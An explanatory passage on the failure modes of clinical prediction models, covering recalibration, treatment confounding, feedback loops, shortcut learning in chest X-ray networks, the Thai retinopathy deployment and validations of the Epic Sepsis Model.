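The intercept, a, raises or lowers all the predictions. The slope, b, spreads them out or pulls them together. If only the overall level is wrong, b stays at 1. Suppose that predictions average 8% but only 4% of patients have the outcome. The necessary shift is about logit(0.04) − logit(0.08) = −3.18 + 2.44 = −0.74. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a logit of −1.39, which becomes −2.12, or a risk of about 11%. The same shift turns 50% into 32%. (Working from the averages is a shortcut. In practice, software finds the value of a that makes the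 corrected predictions match the observed total.)

A slope below 1 corrects predictions that are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that needed a slope of about 0.5 when researchers pooled results from 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. If the intercept, a, is zero, that slope changes a prediction of 90% to 75% and one of 10% to 25%.

Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for Updating a Risk Prediction Model for Cardiac Surgery*, review more thorough options, including revising the model itself, but these need more data. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* explains that complete refitting is not usually the first choice, because it discards the old data and a model fitted to a small new sample may pick up chance patterns. New data can arrive slowly in heart surgery. Van Calster and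 colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome just to test a model, and the Milan hospital had 127 deaths in more than six years.

Recalibration cannot improve how well a model ranks patients. As long as b is positive, their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Recalibrating the Boston neural network, which had an AUROC of 0.525, would have made its predictions well calibrated but almost useless, because nearly everyone would have been given a risk close to the average.

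The formula also cannot correct errors that differ between patients with the same score. In Milan, the low scores for planned operations overestimated risk, and the high scores for urgent ones underestimated it. A slope above 1 might fix both errors if they depended only on the score. But if planned and urgent patients with the same score have different death rates, the formula will still give them the same corrected risk, so the model needs a new or revised term for urgency.

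### Asthma and the effect of treatment

A model can also be well calibrated and still give dangerous advice, because its data include the effects of treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example, from a project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death.

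Patients with asthma and pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective. The prediction that they were at low risk was accurate for patients who received that care. If a hospital had used it to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and they could not tell what similar patterns it contained. In 2015 Caruana's team used data on 14,199 patients to fit a different kind of model, which lets a doctor inspect each feature's effect on a graph. The asthma effect appeared again, and chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk.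 A doctor can delete or redraw a misleading effect in this type of model, but someone has to recognise it first, and few will be as obvious as the asthma one.

External validation might not expose the problem. If other hospitals also sent patients with asthma to intensive care, the model would predict their deaths correctly there too. For the same reason, recalibration would not correct the error.

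### Models that change their own data

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, the resulting treatment changes the outcomes recorded in the data. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents 40 of those from deteriorating.

| | No treatment | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
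| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| All who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |

The model's measured sensitivity has fallen, even though the model is as good as before and 40 patients have avoided harm. If the treatment had saved all 80, measured sensitivity would have been zero.

Retraining can turn this apparent failure into a real one. Suppose the model flags 200 patients, and extra treatment reduces the number who deteriorate from 80 (40%) to 40 (20%). If the model is retrained without accounting for who was treated, it will estimate the risk for patients with the same signs at 20% instead of 40%. With an alert threshold of 30%, the retrained model will no longer flag such patients. Staff may then stop giving them the extra treatment, in which case 40 more of every 200 would deteriorate.

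In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that developers should include the treatments in the model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall. The warning then looks like a false alarm, and staff may lose trust in the model even though it is helping their patients.

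Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated how large the effect could be in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They simulated the use of models on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% in specificity after a single retraining. It also lost 8% to 15% when it was created after a kidney-injury model was already in use. These ranges depend on the simulated behaviour, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much patients will benefit.

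### Self-fulfilling predictions

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps a hospital decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce, so the hospital withholds it from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital cannot learn this from its data because none of them received it.

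van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analysed the problem mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour and reserves treatment for patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most. The following table uses invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind.

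| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 90 | 110 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises because the difference between the two groups has grown. A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But if the hospital then recalibrated the model, the prediction would fall to 20% and seem to justify withholding treatment.

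A higher AUROC can be a good or bad sign, depending on which patients received treatment before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed this for a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody.

| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
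| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

They also proved that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not improved treatment decisions. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients for whom the change made no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration once the hospital starts using it.

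In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and some raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. Accuracy after deployment therefore cannot, by itself, establish whether a model is helping. The simulations do not show how common harmful self-fulfilling predictions are in hospitals, where models use many features and doctors have usually treated some patients and not others.

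### Remedies and their costs

Patient outcomes are a better guide, but simply comparing them before and after hospitals introduce a model can mislead. Deaths after heart surgery in England and Wales fell by about a third between 2001 and 2011, so almost any model introduced early in that decade would have seemed to save lives.

A cluster-randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning some wards, hospitals or clinicians to use the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of a model's safety. But it is expensive and can take years, during which the model may go out of date. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the result may not apply in hospitals with different patients or practices.

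Hospitals can also record what clinicians do after each prediction, though this requires collecting more data. If a model's predictions become less accurate while staff usually follow its advice, the treatment may be working. If accuracy falls while staff usually ignore the advice, the model is probably wrong. Regular updates keep a model in line with current practice, but an update that doesn't account for treatment can build the model's own effect on outcomes into the next version.

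A more fundamental remedy is to change what the model predicts. "Prediction under intervention" estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, such as survival with radiotherapy and survival without it. The hospital could then treat the patients with the largest difference between the two estimates instead of those with the best prospects. Randomised trials provide the most reliable data for such a model, but they are often too small or have not been done. Developers who use ordinary records have to assume that they have measured every important reason why doctors treated one patient and not another. The records must also include similar patients who received each option. If hospitals admitted almost everyone who had both asthma and pneumonia, their records contain very little evidence of how such patients would fare at home.

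## 2015 to 2021: image models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Doctors could find the asthma effect in Caruana's model because one of its features was called "asthma". A neural network that classifies X-rays has no named features, so nobody can simply look up a misleading pattern it has learned. Its input is the brightness of each pixel, and one network widely used for chest X-rays turns those values into a diagnosis through almost seven million adjustable numbers.

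Between 2016 and 2018, image models produced excellent test results. In 2016 a Google team reported that a network could detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, about as well as ophthalmologists. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a network with nine radiologists on 420 chest X-rays, and the network did at least as well on 11 of 14 conditions. Those X-rays came from the hospital that had supplied the training images, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. Testing a model on images from the same source as its training data was normal practice. *CheXpedition* (2020) cites a review in which only 6% of studies of diagnostic image software included external validation.

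### How a network learns a shortcut

During training, the network predicts a label for each image, and the software compares the prediction with the correct label. The software then adjusts all the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images. This strengthens the network's reliance on any pattern that helps predict the label, whether it is a cloudy patch of lung or the metal letter that a technician places on the patient to mark left or right. The letter may even be easier to learn, since it is sharp and bright and looks the same every time, while early pneumonia is faint and varied.

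Developers usually set aside a random share of the images for testing. This reveals when a network has merely memorised its training images, but not when it relies on a shortcut. If one hospital's metal letter goes with pneumonia in the training images, it goes with pneumonia about as often in the test images, so using the letter improves the network's test score too.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

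For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for their X-ray. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

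A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the researchers tested it on each of the two hospitals separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The network could do better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone because Mount Sinai had supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and only 20% of the other images. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined set. The network was well able to apply such a rule. When the researchers trained a network to name the hospital instead of the disease, it was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two hospitals. The metal letters helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify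 the hospital, perhaps because the hospitals processed or compressed their files differently.

To test whether the network exploited the difference in pneumonia rates, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC at home | AUROC in Indiana |
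|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals where it was trained, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, so pooling data from very different hospitals can inflate the test result rather than make a network less brittle.

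### Hip fractures and the scanner

Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital system. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, and it detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. From the same images, networks could also identify the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). A model using only hospital data, such as the scanner, department and order priority, and no X-rays, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

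The researchers then compared the test images that showed a fracture with different groups of images that did not. If the network was detecting fractures from the bone itself, it should still have identified them when the two groups of patients were alike in other ways.

| How the patients without fractures were chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
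| Also similar scanner, department, order priority and other hospital data | 0.52 |

By the last row, the network did no better than guessing. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

Badgeley's team applied the same test to a network from the University of Adelaide, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The test was less demanding because the team had fewer facts to match on, but the Adelaide network also had a better chance of learning what a fracture looks like. It had twice as many training images, a larger share of them showed fractures, and it zoomed in on the hip joint and kept the detail. The Mount Sinai network learned from 572 fracture images, shrunk to 299 pixels on each side. Networks probably rely more on shortcuts when the disease is hard to see in the data.

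Even a shortcut that reliably predicts disease can mislead a radiologist. She already knows that the patient fell and that the emergency department wanted the X-ray urgently. If the network's score partly reflects the same facts and she treats it as fresh evidence from the image, she counts them twice, as MYCIN did when two of its rules relied on one finding. The effect was small in Badgeley's simulation, where combining the network's score with the patient's details as if they were independent gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that analyzed all the data together.

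### COVID-19 and the worst case

In 2020 researchers rushed to build networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few hospitals had released images of infected patients, so many teams took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections, even the style of the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

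The networks did very well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and his co-authors considered other explanations. Simpler networks did no better. Counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it didn't help either, which ruled out the explanation that the infected Spanish patients had normal-looking lungs.

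They also edited images by hand. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one about a million-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold.

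Training on the Spanish images didn't solve the problem, although the positive and negative cases there came from the same region. Those networks did well on new Spanish images and poorly on the original collections. Some shortcuts, including the position of the patient, worked on both the Spanish and the original images, so even the performance that carried over was not all due to signs of disease. As with the asthma effect, external validation can miss a shortcut that hospitals share.

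The clearest example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and that shows up on later X-rays. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 when a drain was visible and 0.770 when it was not. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so such a network could pass many tests, but it would do worst on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

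The COVID-19 networks probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told his computer science department, the Allen School (2021), that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors had a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of untested software.

More careful data produced lower scores that held up on images from other hospitals. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes three published networks that had AUROCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public collection, but could not tell the diagnoses apart on realistic images from hospitals in Leeds. By contrast, the network in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82 on all four of its test sets, three of them from outside the hospital system that trained it. At a fixed threshold, it found only about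 half of the infected patients. A model that relies only on signs of disease may not be able to do much better, because many infected people show few signs on a chest X-ray.

### Many models with the same score

A shortcut is one result of a more general problem called underspecification, in which the training data fit many different models equally well. Suppose a network gives each patient this score:

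score = w × (cloudy lung) + (1 − w) × (marker)

Each item in brackets is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. If sick patients at the home hospital always have both items and healthy patients have neither, every sick patient scores 1 and every healthy patient scores 0, whatever the value of w. At a hospital without the marker, a sick patient scores w. With a threshold of 0.5, a network with w = 0.8 still finds every case, while one with w = 0.3 misses them all. Both networks fit the home data equally well, so which one training produces depends on accidents such as the network's random starting values.

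In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained retinopathy networks that differed only in their random starting point. The networks scored almost the same on photographs from familiar cameras, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Skin-disease networks showed a similar pattern across skin types. A developer who picks the network with the best score on familiar data is therefore choosing more or less at random among networks that will behave differently elsewhere.

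The problem also makes published results hard to check. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers tend to share directions for building a model instead of the model itself, and that the same directions can produce a range of models. His team built and audited hundreds.

Developers can rule out some shortcuts by adding information that the images lack. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020) deals with the direction of the X-ray beam, which can act as a shortcut because patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from the front. Janizek and Erion trained a pneumonia network alongside a second network that predicted the beam's direction from the first network's output, and they penalised the first whenever the second succeeded.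 The resulting model did better at an outside hospital than one trained in the usual way. But this method works only for shortcuts that somebody has already thought of, and it fails when the shortcut and the disease coincide perfectly, as they did in the COVID-19 collections.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Many recent image-reading systems are built on foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. More data and larger networks have reduced the problem but not removed it.

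The evidence is most consistent for networks that read microscope slides of tumours. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined which slides each model represents as similar. Virchow2 was the only model in which a slide's closest neighbours shared its type of cancer more than its hospital. The paper also traced errors to misleading similarities between slides from the same hospital, which suggests that the models used hospital differences in diagnosis as well as recognising them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises that study and a later one of 20 models, none of which was fully robust, though models trained on more data tended to do better.

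In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays. The edits also changed the predictions for other diseases in all four models they tested, two of which were foundation models. An added lung mass, for instance, raised one model's predictions for every disease. Some of that increase may have been justified, because the generator often enlarged the heart too. Training a new network on both real and edited images largely corrected the fault and improved accuracy on outside data for five of six diseases, although the network then tended to miss one disease when another was present.

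Pedersen and colleagues looked for the drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and written reports. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. Its confidence still rose late in processing, where earlier work had found that networks pick up small objects such as drains. This is at best weak evidence of the shortcut, partly because the labels were poor. When the researchers inspected five images labelled as having no drain, three had one.

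### A retinopathy model in Thai clinics

The image networks above relied on the wrong part of the picture. Google's retinopathy model had a different problem in Thailand, where nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read the pictures. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reported that the model found 97% of the cases that needed referral in images from the national screening programme, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. All 25,326 images in that test were clear enough to grade.

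Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed the model in use in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. The system rejected any photograph below a fixed quality standard to avoid unreliable results. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Few of the clinics had a room they could darken, and pupils stay small in a bright room, which makes the photographs dim.

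Rejecting an unclear photograph is sensible, since a patient who is wrongly given the "all clear" could lose their sight. But the study's protocol required a referral to an eye specialist for every patient with a rejected image, so someone with healthy eyes could face a long journey and lose a day's pay. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they could read themselves, and some of them discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections added to the delays.

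In these clinics, rigidity and brittleness made each other worse. The quality standard would have rejected few pictures in a well-equipped clinic, but here it rejected one in five, and the protocol did not let the nurse make an exception. The eventual remedy changed the protocol but not the model. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

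A larger study of the system, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and a specialist checked every image. The model was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy. Nearly a third of patients needed a referral because of disease, ungradable images or poor vision.

### Does a model have to work everywhere?

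Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that a model can be worth using in one hospital even if it fails in others. They imagine a large hospital that builds a model to identify patients at risk of a contagious bowel infection. The model helps to prevent outbreaks there but performs badly at a small rural hospital, because the large hospital has a programme to control the use of antibiotics and the rural one does not. The large hospital still has no reason to give up a model that protects its patients. In their view, insisting that one model suit every hospital often produces a model that is mediocre everywhere, since local practices help to predict what will happen to a patient.

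This is persuasive when staff know which local conditions a model depends on. If hospital A ends its antibiotic programme, its staff know that the model needs attention. When a model relies on a hidden shortcut, staff don't know which changes matter, and those changes can happen within the same hospital.

Zech and colleagues found a likely shortcut at Mount Sinai. Their network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images themselves. A pneumonia model that had learned to associate the ward scanners with disease would do well in tests at Mount Sinai until the emergency department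 bought the same make. It would then overestimate the risk for emergency patients who were no sicker than before.

Futoma and colleagues want every model tested on later patients at its own hospital and kept under close monitoring, and they want developers to ask whether it is "right for the right reasons". Testing at another hospital is still one of the easiest ways to find out, even for a model that will never be used there. If accuracy drops, the model may still be safe at its own hospital, but the staff should look for what it depends on before they next replace a scanner.

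Local models also favour hospitals with the data and staff to build them. *Generalisability through local validation* (Mitchell, Dee and Celi, 2021), which shares a co-author with Futoma's paper, warns that leaving regions with little data out of medical AI could worsen health inequality. Hospital B may have too few infections to train its own model, so it would still have to decide whether to trust one built elsewhere.

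## 2020 to 2026: deterioration and treatment predictions in new hospitals and trials

Hundreds of American hospitals have faced the same decision as hospital B over one product, the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems released it in 2018 as part of its electronic record. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cites a statement by Epic's chief executive that the record serves 54% of patients in the United States.

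Epic's original model is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum with a limit on the size of the weights. It gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six. Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters at three other health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

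### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patients' later diagnoses. It used records from Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63.

| | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 (7% of all) |
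| Model raised an alert | 6,971 (18% of all) |
| Alert was correct | 843 (12% of alerts) |
| Model missed the sepsis | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Alert was correct and the patient had not received timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

The last row matters most for patients. In the other 660 correct alerts, clinicians already gave antibiotics on time. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped them treat sooner.

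In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh attributed the gap between Epic's figures and his team's to their different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients.

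Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed", as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is a fair point, since 183 late treatments in under a year is a lot. But Epic's argument about the threshold doesn't answer the main criticism. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC.

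### More alerts from fewer patients

Michigan had switched the alerts off once, in April 2020, before the validation appeared. Finlayson and colleagues attributed the surge in alerts to a change in the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and its figures suggest a simpler cause for at least part of the surge.

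Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it (6,634 compared with 10,159) because they had cancelled planned operations. Alerts nevertheless rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The cancellations removed many healthier patients, but this would have raised the share only to 14% even if none of the missing patients had alerts, and it would not have increased the number of alerts. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker or had COVID-19.

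The study didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If so, the surge was largely a covariate shift, with more patients of a kind that had always scored highly. The alerts still would not have been useful, because they led to procedures designed for bacterial sepsis when nurses had no time to spare.

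### Nine hospitals in one network

Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared the original Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals in the same network. The model ranked patients less well where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. A fast pulse and low blood pressure stand out in someone recovering from a routine operation, but half the patients on a cancer ward may have them for other reasons.

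They concluded that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. But sepsis is also rarer in those hospitals, which means more false alarms per real case unless the model's better ranking of patients makes up for it.

### Learning from the doctor's suspicion

Doctors who suspect sepsis order a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and these orders go into the record. A model that uses them can score well because they reflect what the doctor already suspects. Researchers call this label leakage because the data used to make the prediction already contain information about the answer.

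Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 60 of the other 950. A model that only flags patients with a blood culture order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 94% and an AUROC of 0.87. Before the doctors place their orders, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The model would look excellent in a study of whole hospital stays, but it could never alert a doctor to a patient she had not already suspected of having an infection.

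To find out how much of the Epic model's accuracy arose this way, Kamran and colleagues analysed 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time with fewer of its scores. The final calculation used only the scores up to the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
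|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Since 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 5% means that an alert gave staff almost no information. Many validations count only predictions made before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. This does not remove the problem, because in 85% of cases clinicians had already ordered one of these tests or treatments by then. SEP-1, the federal sepsis measure, encourages such early orders.

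Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told the University of Michigan that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". But leakage does not explain the whole drop. Records also contain less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. The researchers built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. More than half of the Epic model's drop could therefore reflect the limited information available about a patient in the first hours.

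The final test may also be too strict. A lactate test was the first order in 47% of the sepsis cases, and more than a third of lactate orders came from pre-set bundles. Some doctors may have ordered the test as a routine precaution without suspecting sepsis. They could still have learned something from an alert an hour later.

### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in August 2022. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that company documents advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The new version replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long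 series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own past patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

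| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version did better at every site than the original, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement also held in a test similar to Kamran's. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

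The differences between sites remain large. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan's threshold but not at any of the others, so a hospital that used another site's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The model again ranked patients best where sepsis was rarest, with the highest AUROC at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. However, MetroHealth's alerts were correct less often than Oregon's, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

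These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model had flagged a septic patient whom every clinician overlooked, the study would have counted a false alarm. The alerts were also live, and an alert that prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics made the patient more likely to meet that definition. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is some reassurance, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

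In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. A meta-analysis found that results for Epic's tools varied widely between studies. According to TechTarget, Epic responded that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. Those studies are still relevant to hospitals that use a first-generation model.

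### One patient, hundreds of scores

A patient who stays for three days receives about 300 scores from the sepsis model, so researchers have to decide which of them to count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version of the model was running without showing its scores to staff.

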